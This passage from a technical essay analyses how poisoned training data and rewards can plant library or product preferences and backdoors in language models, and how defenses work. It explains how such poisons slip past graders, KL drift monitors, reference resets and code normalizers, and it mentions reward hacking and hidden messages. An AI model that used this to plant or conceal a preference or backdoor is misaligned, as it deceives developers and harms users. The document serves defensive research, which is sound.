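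Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama-2-13B was much less affected than Llama-2-7B. The amount of poison had a more predictable effect. When Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5 percent, mentions grew roughly exponentially. In their fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four.

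The attack reduced answer quality in two of the three models checked, measured by how often a model's answers beat the dataset's own preferred answers for helpfulness. For Llama-3-8B, this rate fell from 71 percent to between 49 and 56 percent, depending on the target. For Qwen1.5-14B, the model most susceptible to the attack, it fell from 58 percent to between 26 and 51 percent. Phi-2, which barely learned the attack, did as well as before or better. A strong preference may therefore lower quality enough for a grader to penalize it, which gives an attacker a reason to settle for a mild one.

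A model can also learn to rank an answer higher without often giving it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 percent of the preference pairs favored a negative view of AI when a trigger was present. The models learned this ranking, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the responses but can't write any of the training answers. With 10 percent of the feedback poisoned, the model wrote the targeted insecure code in 60 percent of open-ended coding answers. Poisoning the same share did not make it describe an invented animal as real in open-ended answers. Even with half of 10,000 feedback examples poisoned, the model gave such false answers only 16 percent of the time in a preliminary test.

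The researchers conclude that strengthening an existing tendency is easier than teaching something new. If so, a library the model already uses occasionally would be a better target than an unknown one, although they didn't test libraries or products. The invented brand's success in the 2023 study seems to contradict this, but there the attacker wrote the training answers and only needed the model to repeat a name.

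In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) hid the promotion in training examples on an unrelated subject. For instance, they altered the written reasoning in chemistry examples but kept the questions and the correct final answers. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on these examples then gave biased recommendations on a topic such as online privacy. Chaudhari and colleagues report success rates above 70 percent. They also report that the models improved by 10 to 15 percent on three reasoning benchmarks, which would encourage developers to use the poisoned data. A grader that checked only final answers would have passed every poisoned example. Language models that checked the reasoning could detect the attack, but only by also rejecting many clean examples.

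These promotion experiments trained models of up to 32 billion parameters by imitation or on preferences. The library experiment in shared training bears more directly on what reward training can instill.

### What models choose without an attacker

Models also favor some libraries without any known attack. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, none newer than 2024, on 525 Python tasks. The prompts asked for an outside library but didn't name one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

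The models often preferred an established library to a similar one that was gaining popularity faster on the code-hosting site GitHub:

| Purpose | Established library | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, no tasks |
| Web servers | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% of responses |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16% of responses |

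Models also favored Python when choosing a programming language. Twist and colleagues asked them for five kinds of program for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because it is slow. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

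Newer models have strong defaults too. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as adding a database, across three Claude models. The agent chose Stripe for 91 percent of its identifiable payment picks. It never chose Redux, a well-known library for managing the state of web applications, in 88 picks in that category. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether a tool's high share reflects its quality or how often it appears in training data. Their company, Amplifying (2026), sells this kind of measurement to toolmakers, so it benefits if the subject seems important.

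The choice also depends on the project. Claude Code always picked Vercel to host the JavaScript web projects, but usually picked Railway for the Python one. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that in real repositories, agents' imports follow common practice in each programming language, and the dependencies they add are mostly for testing and development. Amplifying also found that asking the same questions in English and Chinese leads to different choices.

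These preferences can change sharply from one model to the next. In the February 2026 study, LaunchDarkly beat PostHog 17 picks to 3 among services for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that Fable, a later Anthropic model, never picked LaunchDarkly, and that PostHog won the category. Amplifying attributes the change to PostHog's bundling of several products, but a planted preference could look the same to an outside observer.

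An uneven baseline therefore makes poisoning hard to prove. Unpoisoned models already give some tools a share of more than 90 percent, and shares can change a lot between versions, so neither a large share nor a sudden rise proves much. Toolmakers also openly try to influence agents. Amplifying offers to help them change their documentation and then rerun the same task to see whether the results improve.

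Even a comparison with a clean training run might not show whether someone planted the preference deliberately. If only the suspect environments produced it, the cause could still be innocent. For example, a supplier's engineers might have written tasks around the library they normally use.

### From 5 to 15 percent

Suppose a model uses a certain library for reading dates in 5 percent of the programs where it would be suitable, and poisoned training raises this to 15 percent. The library works well and is harmless.

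A grader checks each program separately and passes it if it works. Of every 15 programs that use the library, five would have used it anyway, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other ten, so a grader that rejected the ten would also reject the five.

A user who asks for 20 suitable programs a year can't tell from experience whether their model is poisoned. On average, they would see the library about once a year with the clean model and three times with the poisoned one. But in any given year, there is about an 8 percent chance of seeing it three or more times with the clean model, and about a 4 percent chance of never seeing it with the poisoned one.

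The developer would find about 150 uses instead of 50 in 1,000 suitable programs, too large a difference to be chance. They would know that the preference had changed but not why. Someone outside the company might see only the library's total downloads. If the model's programs had accounted for a tenth of that total, tripling the downloads from its programs would raise the total by 20 percent, which could look like ordinary growth.

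A small effect per training update can produce this shift. The odds of using the library rise from 1:19 to 3:17, a factor of about 3.4. If each update raised the odds by 0.1%, the shift would take about 1,200 updates.

### A dependency that turns malicious later

The mildest harm is commercial. Users pay for one service when another would have suited them better, and a competitor loses sales without knowing why.

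A library can do more damage if it changes after training. A developer might read every line of the date library in the payments example during training and rightly approve it. A year later, the library's owner, or an attacker who had taken over the owner's account, could publish a version that steals passwords.

The date library contained no malicious code at training time, so no check then could have found any. In the XZ Utils case, by contrast, the backdoor was already in the release that distributions accepted. A training grader could have rejected the date library only for some other reason, such as that the code didn't need it.

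The person who exploits the preference may not be the one who planted it. A company might promote its own library purely for profit, and wider use would make the library a more attractive target for thieves. If the model wrote 100,000 programs a month that could use the library, raising the share that do from 5 to 15 percent would put it into 10,000 more of them.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a program that uses a library also takes in the packages that library depends on. The malicious code could therefore be in a package that appears nowhere in the program the model wrote.

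Programmers can limit the danger by pinning a library, which means specifying the exact version a program installs. Pinning prevents unexpected updates but delays security fixes, and a new program might pin the malicious version. Once someone discovers the malicious release, the developer can block the library by name without retraining the model, though programs already in use would still need repair.

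### Comparison, rotation and disclosure

A developer can look for a planted preference by giving the model tasks that several libraries handle equally well and counting how often it picks each one. The count should come from code the model writes, since the models Twist and colleagues tested often didn't use the libraries they recommended. The tasks should also vary in project and wording. Ong and Vikati report an average stability of 76 percent when they asked for the same kind of tool in five ways.

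The developer could rule out quality as the reason for a choice by offering the model both the suspect library and an identical copy with another name. The model might still favor the original because it had seen that name more often in ordinary code, so the developer should run the same test on a clean model. Neither comparison would reveal a preference that depends on an unknown trigger. Without the trigger, most of the models Fu and colleagues poisoned mentioned the targets about as often as clean models did.

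Another defense is to rotate which libraries the training tasks make available. Suppose half the copies of each task have the date library installed, and functions pass 90 percent of the time when the libraries they import are installed. A model that always imports the date library would pass only 45 percent of the time, so training would discourage the habit. But a model that first checks what is installed would avoid this penalty and could still choose the library whenever it was available, which might be nearly always after deployment. The developer also has to control the rotation, because a supplier who decides what each task installs could undo it.

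A developer could tell an agent which libraries it may use, rather than change what is installed. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a research plan, with no results yet, to test whether lists of approved or prohibited libraries change what agents choose. The lists would draw on the five most downloaded packages for each decision.

Disclosure is most useful against commercial favoritism. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes that a model's owner could use the same methods for advertising. A developer could publish any paid preferences and require suppliers to declare financial ties to the products in their tasks. An attacker would probably declare nothing, but the developer could use honest declarations to decide which libraries to test first. If the model then favored a library whose owner had an undeclared tie to the supplier,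 that tie would be evidence of intent, which usage counts alone can't provide.

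## Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Testing a model on interchangeable libraries reveals a planted preference only if the developer thinks to include the right library. A penalty for drifting from a reference model needs no list of suspects, because it makes every change in the model's behavior cost some reward. Developers usually measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt,

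KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes output y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, and the sum covers every possible output. In words, the formula takes the outputs the trained model writes, asks how many times more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model goes from using a library in 5 percent of its functions to 15 percent and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.15 log(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 log(0.85/0.95), or about 0.07 nats.

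### How far a small bonus moves the model

With the penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. Raising the probability of an output y slightly changes the objective at a rate of R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1), where R(y) is the output's reward. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every output, since otherwise the model could gain by shifting probability from one output to another. Solving for π(y) gives

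π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

If every payments function passes and earns 1, and a dishonest grader adds a bonus ε to those that import the library, the formula multiplies the odds of the import by exp(ε/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as linear differences in reward becoming exponential differences in probability. With a bonus of 0.01, an import that starts with a probability of 1 percent ends at 1.1 percent if β is 0.1, 2.7 percent if β is 0.01, and 99.6 percent if β is 0.001.

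These figures assume unscaled rewards and training that has fully converged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's optimum differs for two reasons. Its penalty in effect measures the divergence with the two models' roles swapped, which replaces the exponential with another formula. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also makes the penalty act as if β were multiplied by that standard deviation. Their equations for large groups give the last two columns of this table, which again assumes that every function passes:

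| β | Exponential formula | GRPO's penalty, unscaled rewards | GRPO's penalty, scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The size of the bonus has no effect on the last column. When only the bonus makes the rewards differ, a smaller bonus also reduces the standard deviation, which weakens the penalty in proportion. Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better-rewarded of two answers ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small the difference in reward. Smaller groups help only a little, since the import still reaches 90 percent with groups of two and β at 0.1. Keeping the import under 3 percent would take a β of about 10, according to the large-group equation.

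Failures restore some of the penalty's strength. If one function in eight fails, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.033. A real run may also stop long before it converges. While 1 percent of functions contain the import, 92 percent of groups of eight have no function with it and can't reinforce it. Still, a developer who wants the protection in the first column has to drop the scaling and use the original form of the divergence.

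### A brake and an alarm

Developers can subtract the KL divergence from the reward during training to limit drift, or they can monitor its average and investigate a rise. A rare trigger affects these two uses very differently.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one training prompt in a thousand, and that training raises the rate of the side behavior on those prompts from 1 to 100 percent. The divergence on a triggered prompt is then log(100), or about 4.6 nats, but if nothing else changes, the average over all prompts rises by about 0.005 nats. Ordinary learning would hide this rise, because raising a pass rate from 50 to 100 percent takes at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every prompt where it happens, about 150 times the average rise from the trigger.

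A trigger's rarity doesn't weaken the penalty, because the objective weighs reward against divergence on the same prompt. With β at 0.1, always producing the behavior on a triggered prompt incurs a penalty equal to 0.46 in reward, which a bonus of 0.01 can't offset.

With a very small β, the penalty can let an untriggered import rise from 1 percent to almost every function, but the rise adds more than 4 nats of divergence from the reference model on each suitable prompt, which a developer might notice. A mild preference is harder to prevent with the penalty and harder to notice in the divergence. Raising a library's share from 5 to 15 percent adds 0.07 nats on suitable prompts and, by the exponential formula, requires a reward bonus of only 1.2 times β.

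### Why many recipes drop the penalty

Many recent training recipes leave out the penalty. Blagoev and colleagues omitted it from their main experiments because, they say, it doesn't help the model learn and computing it requires keeping a second model in memory. They cite DAPO, VAPO, and Liu, Chen and colleagues as having proposed the same. In early 2025, the default penalty weight, β, was 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. Vojnovic and Yun suggest that at this value the reward may largely determine the result.

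Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the most detailed evidence on how the penalty affects training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems with β between 0.05 and 1. In the set-ups that trained stably, the models performed better with lower β.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, which saves time by learning from rollouts that older copies of the model wrote. Highly asynchronous runs were unstable without a penalty and stable with β at 0.005. A developer may therefore keep the penalty for stability, but at a strength that offers limited protection against poisoning. At that strength, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the import's frequency from 1 percent to about 7 percent, according to the exponential formula.

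Some penalties do nothing to keep the model close to the reference model. Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible output, so training software estimates it from rollouts. The software can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the text. Subtracting this estimate from the reward pushes the model toward the reference, but adding it to the loss gives a push that averages exactly zero and only adds noise. Shah and colleagues found that several runs with this estimate in the loss became unstable, while others performed about as well as runs without a penalty.

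GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss. It trains stably, but it pushes the model to reduce the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Both estimates measure KL correctly on average, so a developer could see an accurate KL reading on a chart while the penalty did nothing to limit drift. Checking that the settings file includes a penalty is therefore not enough to confirm that it works.

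### How far a model drifts without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found evidence in *RL's Razor* that reward training tends to stay close to its starting point even without a penalty for drifting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Training by imitation reached similar performance on the new tasks but lost much more of the model's earlier ability. They attributed the difference to the source of the training text, because in further comparisons, methods that learned from the model's own outputs drifted less than methods that learned from outside examples.

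Drift also predicted how much a model forgot. The divergence from the starting model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence in its swapped form here. They caution that they haven't tested this at the scale of the largest models.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward leads to the model closest to the starting one among all models that always pass. If the model can represent any distribution of outputs, this closest model is the starting model with its failures removed. Suppose the starting model imports the library in 1 percent of payments functions, and that 90 percent of functions with the import pass, compared with 80 percent of those without it. After training, 1.12 percent of payments functions would have the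 import, the same share as among the starting model's passing functions. A poison that relies on correlated tasks would then have almost no effect.

This limit does not apply to the other three sources of reward for a poison. If a prompt makes the side behavior a condition of passing, even the always-passing model closest to the reference shows the behavior every time. With a hidden bonus, the reward is no longer pass-or-fail, and only functions with the import earn the maximum. Supplied completions come from the attacker, not the model, so neither the theorem nor the experiments cover them.

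Real training may also depart from the ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model can't represent the ideal result exactly and β is small, training tends to concentrate on a few passing outputs, because any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the reward objective itself and says the penalty only opposes it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose restoring variety by raising the reward for good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. If the graders ignore which library a function imports, those outputs could include functions that use an obscure one.

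The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a cue paired only with factual questions during training also triggered useless searches on math problems.

If a side behavior needs little drift, staying close to the starting model can even help the attacker, because the model keeps the ordinary skills that a developer tests. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who found that poisoned reward training left benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised poisoning lowered them.

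### Large rewards for little drift

If rewards have no upper limit, even a strict cap on drift may not prevent reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than exponentially. They prove that for any such reward, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward while their divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

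Suppose that one output in 100,000 gets a mistaken reward of 1,000, and that training raises its frequency to one in 1,000. The average reward rises by about 1, but the divergence from the reference model is less than 0.005 nats. If the extreme rewards are errors, the model may be no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that outcomes improve without limit as the penalty weakens.

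They tested two openly available reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that one of these models scored unusually high. A policy that wrote the best such text 1 percent of the time would have diverged from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gained about 0.03 in reward.

A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to the payments example. It could become relevant if a grader rewarded something with no upper limit, such as how much money a trading program makes in a simulation. The theorem assumes that a developer loses because a faulty reward is high, but the import can do harm without an extreme reward. The attacker needs only a small, steady advantage and a behavior that diverges from the reference model by few nats.

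### Stronger, selective and moving penalties

Blagoev and colleagues got minimal protection against their inserted phrase with β at 0.01 and 0.1, although raising β is the obvious defense. The exponential formula suggests why. Their poisoned completions could earn 1 on problems where most honest completions earned 0, so the phrase's advantage was much closer to 1 than to 0.01. With an advantage of 1 and a β of 0.1, the formula raises a behavior's probability from 1 to 99.6 percent, and GRPO's scaling would weaken the penalty further.

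Raising β to 1 would hold such a behavior at 2.7 percent. But it would also hold a correct method at 2.7 percent if the model used that method in 1 percent of its first attempts and no other method passed. The penalty can limit the poisoned behavior without also limiting the correct method only if the poison's reward is much smaller than the task's, as with a hidden bonus under unscaled rewards.

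*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar limit when a grader's errors favor wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model eventually gives only wrong answers. Any positive β prevents this, but as β shrinks, the share of wrong answers the model settles at gets arbitrarily close to 100%.

A selective penalty would apply a high β only to tokens irrelevant to the task, such as an unrequested import, and leave the model free to learn the rest. Training software can treat tokens differently. For example, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) switches off both the reward's influence and the KL penalty on the final answer's tokens, so that training has to improve the reasoning before them. This works because the answer's position is known.

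Nothing marks an import as irrelevant, and the payments function might use the library to add up the totals. If a developer had a tool that could reliably identify irrelevant tokens, they could use it to reject the poisoned functions. Blagoev and colleagues object that scoring every token requires a model already good at the task, and that objection applies here too. A developer could still use a selective penalty for parts of a program that are easy to locate and that the task shouldn't change, such as the list of imports.

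Resetting the reference lets the model drift further from its starting point. The developer usually does this by periodically replacing the reference model with the current model, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further learning. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. Zhang et al. (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, include repeated reference updates in a method they describe as stable and scalable.

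Each reset of the reference model removes the penalty on earlier drift. With a bonus of 0.01 and a β of 0.01, each phase trained to convergence multiplies the import's odds by 2.7. Starting from 1 percent, the import reaches 60 percent after five phases and 99.6 percent after ten. The ten-phase result is the same as training to convergence with a β of 0.001 and no resets. The KL reading also returns to zero at each reset, so a developer who uses it as an alarm should keep measuring against the original model.

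The developer could instead go back to the original model. That would remove the import along with everything else the model had learned since, and the import could return if the developer kept using the same environments.

The penalty could also measure drift differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that research on RLVR has neglected alternatives to the standard KL divergence that might prevent models from losing earlier skills. A different measure would change the size of the penalty on each behavior, as the first two columns of the table show, but it would still count both the import and a new way of solving the task as drift.

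### When the reference model is poisoned

All of this assumes that the reference model is clean. If the base model was released with a backdoor, or if the reference model was trained on poisoned demonstrations before reward training, the penalty preserves the backdoor. By the exponential formula, two outputs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A backdoor that works on 99 percent of triggered prompts therefore still works on 99 percent of them after reward training if the graders don't check for it.

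The drift penalty also makes the backdoor harder to remove. Suppose the developer discovers the behavior and deducts 0.5 from the reward of every output that shows it. With β at 0.1, under the formula, the backdoor still works on 40 percent of triggered prompts. Without the drift penalty, continued training on those prompts would push that figure toward zero.

A developer who treated drift as a sign of tampering would also suspect the repair instead of the backdoor. On triggered prompts, a model that keeps the backdoor shows no drift, while cutting the behavior from 99 to 1 percent produces a divergence of 4.5 nats.

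Using a reference model from another source doesn't solve this. Unlike the results in Wheeler's compiler check, the outputs of two language models without backdoors differ on almost every prompt, so a large divergence between two models isn't evidence that either has a backdoor.

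## Reducing the choices left to the model

Graders and a drift penalty can't cover every choice a model makes when it writes a program, but a developer can also remove some of those choices. If every payments function must use Python's built-in arithmetic, a poison can't influence the choice of library. At the extreme, the developer can require a canonical output, the only permitted form of an answer. All correct answers to a task are then identical, as in the bit-for-bit comparison of compilers.

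Network engineers used this idea against a similar problem. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering a network for attacks, but internet protocols let a sender transmit the same content in several ways. For example, an attacker can split an attack into fragments, and a monitor that doesn't reassemble them will miss it. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes a traffic normalizer, which sits in the path of the traffic and removes such ambiguities. A normalizer can make some changes without affecting recipients, such as altering the padding in a packet, which they ignore. But according to the paper, the more a normalizer does, the more memory it needs, the more it slows traffic and the more it interferes with what the two ends are communicating.

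Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, applied the idea to hidden messages. Their active warden alters traffic just enough to destroy a hidden message while keeping the traffic acceptable to its users. They are highly confident that a warden can completely eliminate some hidden channels in structured data, where a specification determines what the recipient needs. In unstructured data, such as pictures, the warden can only make changes that people wouldn't notice. But Hopper, Langford and von Ahn report that, in theory, a sender can hide messages that survive a warden's changes. Code falls between structured and unstructured data, because it has a strict grammar but also contains names, comments and design choices meant for people.

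### Counting the choices

Suppose that payments functions with the same grade can differ in five ways:

| Choice | Options | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Library for the arithmetic | 4 | An import allowlist |
| Response to a malformed date | 3 | Nothing yet |
| Way of grouping payments by month | 4 | Nothing yet |
| Names and layout | 8 | Automatic formatting and renaming |
| Comments | 6 | Automatic removal |

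Together, the five choices allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 2,304 programs. Singling one out takes log₂ 2,304, or about 11.2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fixing the first, fourth and fifth choices leaves 12 programs, or about 3.6 bits.

That would be real progress against hidden messages, since a sender who could smuggle 1,000 bits in 90 programs would now need about 280. But the number of bits is a poor measure of the harm a poison can do. Suppose the model can respond to a malformed date by stopping with an error, skipping the record and reporting it, or skipping it silently. Only the last leaves payments out of the totals without anyone knowing. Choosing between it and the two safe responses takes only one bit, and the model can still make that choice. Names, layout and comments accounted for 5.6 of the 7.6 bits removed, and most of those differences were harmless.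 A developer should therefore start with the choices that could do the most damage, even if they have few options.

### What each method removes

Restricting the model to a bare answer removes the most choices. In the payments example, the model would submit only the monthly totals, in calendar order and with two decimal places, and no program. A bare answer suits many math problems but is useless to someone who wants a program. The restriction would also have to cover the reasoning before the answer, where Blagoev and colleagues' inserted phrase appeared. A model that couldn't write out its reasoning would probably solve fewer hard problems.

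Automatic formatting and renaming remove much of a program's style without changing what it does. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, processed 3,084 short Python solutions from 12 models. Their software removed comments and type annotations, gave local variables standard names and formatted all the code the same way. For the five models they retested, each solution passed or failed as before. For some pairs of models, the two models' solutions became identical on about a third of the tasks.

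Normalized solutions still differed enough for a simple trained classifier to match 58 to 96 percent of them to the right model, depending on the pair of models. After removing comments and spacing from programs, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, identified the model that wrote them with 91 percent accuracy, and with 93 percent accuracy after shortening names. They attribute this to the programs' structure and how data moves through them. Barkhordar and Thapa's software also keeps imports and text strings, so the attacker's library would survive.

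Normalizing code removes the comments and descriptive names that help people read it. The normalizing software can introduce errors, and one early version broke imports inside functions. A standard layout is also risky if the model already has a backdoor. The trigger in Tran and colleagues' attack was a formatting style, so a developer who happened to choose that style for all code would set off the backdoor everywhere.

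### Rewarding small edits

A developer who wants existing code changed can ask for a minimal diff, the smallest set of changes that does the job. Models often change far more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average score for unnecessary changes to a function from 0.195 to 0.131.

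Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a method like GRPO. A repair that passed its tests earned 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair earned −0.2. On kinds of bug not in the training data, the model repaired 78.2 percent of functions, with an average excess of 0.050. A model rewarded only for correctness repaired 73.5 percent, with an average excess of 0.189. The edit penalty didn't reduce general coding ability, and the tendency toward small edits carried over to real bugs in Java, which was not in the training data.

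*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on changes from real Rust projects. The reward was a score for building and passing tests multiplied by a score for small edits, measured against the developer's own edit. Training roughly halved the size of the model's edits. The edited code also passed all its tests more often, except on functions the original model had written.

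But the trained model returned about 20 percent of functions unchanged, and it often failed to apply a requested rename throughout a function. The reward formula helps explain why. A correct edit the same size as the developer's scores about 0.75, but one that changes one and a half times as many characters and lines scores about 0.57. Returning the old function scores about 0.6 if it still builds and passes its old tests, so making no change can score higher than a correct but somewhat long edit.

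A developer who rewards small edits needs both examples that call for an edit and examples that don't, so that the model learns when to change code and when to leave it alone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes data in which 13,749 of 65,914 examples call for no edit.

### Allowlists, interfaces and restatement

An import allowlist removes the most choice when it approves only one library for each purpose. The developer can enforce it by installing nothing else in the training environment, so any program that needs another library fails its tests. The list could probably be short, since the models that Twist and colleagues tested relied on few libraries. But a list based on the libraries those models used would favor established ones and exclude newer ones that might suit some tasks better. An allowlist also offers no protection if an approved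 library later becomes malicious.

A fixed interface can remove a choice that an allowlist leaves to the model. Suppose the developer's own code reads the payment records, stops at any malformed date and passes only valid records to the model's function. The model no longer decides how to handle malformed dates, so the dangerous bit in the example is gone. However, an error in the interface affects every program that uses it, and a program that needs to recover from bad dates can't. If an outside supplier writes the interface, the supplier makes the choice instead of the model.

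In restatement, a second model reads a solution and writes its own version. This can remove features that no formatter has a rule for, such as an odd code structure. But the new version also reflects the second model's own tendencies. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested three models on rewriting personal stories. When asked simply to improve the stories, the models changed 13 measures of style by an average of about 1.1 standard deviations. Telling them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change only to about 0.8. The three models also differed in how much they changed, so the choice of rewriting model matters.

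The second model can remove more if it never sees the original solution. To keep a developer's style out of repairs to faulty code, Zhong and colleagues had one copy of a model read the developer's correct version and write a repair plan in ordinary language. Another copy wrote the repair from the plan without seeing the correct version. This could also keep an attacker's import out of a restated solution, as long as the plan didn't mention the library.

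### Where the restriction has to act

Suppose a formatter strips the comments from a function before the graders receive it. A rubric grader that would have penalized a product recommendation in a comment can no longer detect it. But if the function passes, training still reinforces the text the model wrote, including the comment.

Let N(y) be the normalized form of an output y. If the graders score N(y) instead of y, the reward depends only on φ(N(y)), so all outputs with the same normalized form earn the same reward. Normalizing only for the graders therefore lets a poison change more of the output without affecting the reward. Zhu and colleagues' edit measure has this gap because it compares only function bodies, with comments removed. It wouldn't count a product recommendation in a comment or an import at the top of the file as excess.

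A developer who also normalizes the deployed model's output protects users from whatever the formatter removes. But the habit stays in the model and would reappear wherever someone used the model without the formatter.

Another option is to train on the normalized text. If the normalizer deletes the attacker's import from every function, a pass can no longer reinforce it. Training doesn't discourage the import either, because every function in a group lacks it and the group's advantages sum to zero.

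The model now learns from text it didn't write, which makes GRPO's weights wrong. Suppose the model uses the standard layout in one function in ten, and the formatter converts the other nine. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the rollouts. At the start of an update, the two models are the same, so the ratio is 1. The correct weight is 0.1, because the formatter has made the layout ten times as common as it was in the model's own output. To calculate such weights in general, the developer would have to add up the probabilities of every text that the formatter could have turned into the one in training.

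*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training can become unstable when it discourages text that the current model would be unlikely to write. Its training method leaves out failed rollouts that differ too much from what the current model would write. A formatter could create many such rollouts.

A developer could instead train the model to imitate normalized solutions, since imitation can use text the model didn't write. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training can generalize poorly and weaken general coding ability. A model trained to imitate minimal repairs fixed 93.2 percent of familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8 percent of new ones. Its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6 to 17.7 percent, while reward training left the score at 33.2 percent.

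Restricting the model as it writes avoids rewriting. Before the model picks each token, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. If the model would normally choose the approved library 20 percent of the time and the software forbids the alternatives, the model will choose the approved library every time. If the training calculation leaves out the restriction, it will assign that choice a probability of 20 percent instead of 100 percent.

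*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same mismatch with a different restriction, one that stops the model from choosing very unlikely tokens. The software records which tokens it blocked and blocks them again when it calculates the update. The paper reports that this helped the model keep to one language during training.

A restriction applied in both places can still leave the model's underlying preference unchanged. If only one library is permitted, its probability is 1 whatever the model's weights are, so training can't change the weights through that choice. The old preference could return once the developer lifts the restriction.

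A model may even come to depend on a restriction. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, but training normally uses only one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) restricts a model to this standard split and then trains it further, on the reasoning that this frees the parameters the model used to follow the split for other uses. A model trained this way could follow the standard split less reliably without the restriction, so a developer should keep such restrictions in place after deployment. The software can also enforce only rules that it can check on unfinished text. For example, it can block an import by name, but it can't check halfway through a function whether the finished edit will be minimal.

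Experiments in robotics suggest a way to teach a model the preference as well as enforce it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that offer a system only safe actions with methods that replace unsafe actions after the system chooses them. In tests on a pendulum and a simple flying robot, replacement worked best on average, and deducting reward whenever the safety check intervened improved performance further. A developer could likewise deduct a little reward whenever a normalizer removes an import, which would make the import a checked feature that training discourages. These control tasks are much simpler than writing code, so the comparison between methods may not carry over, but the penalty is easy to add.

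### When fewer choices do harm

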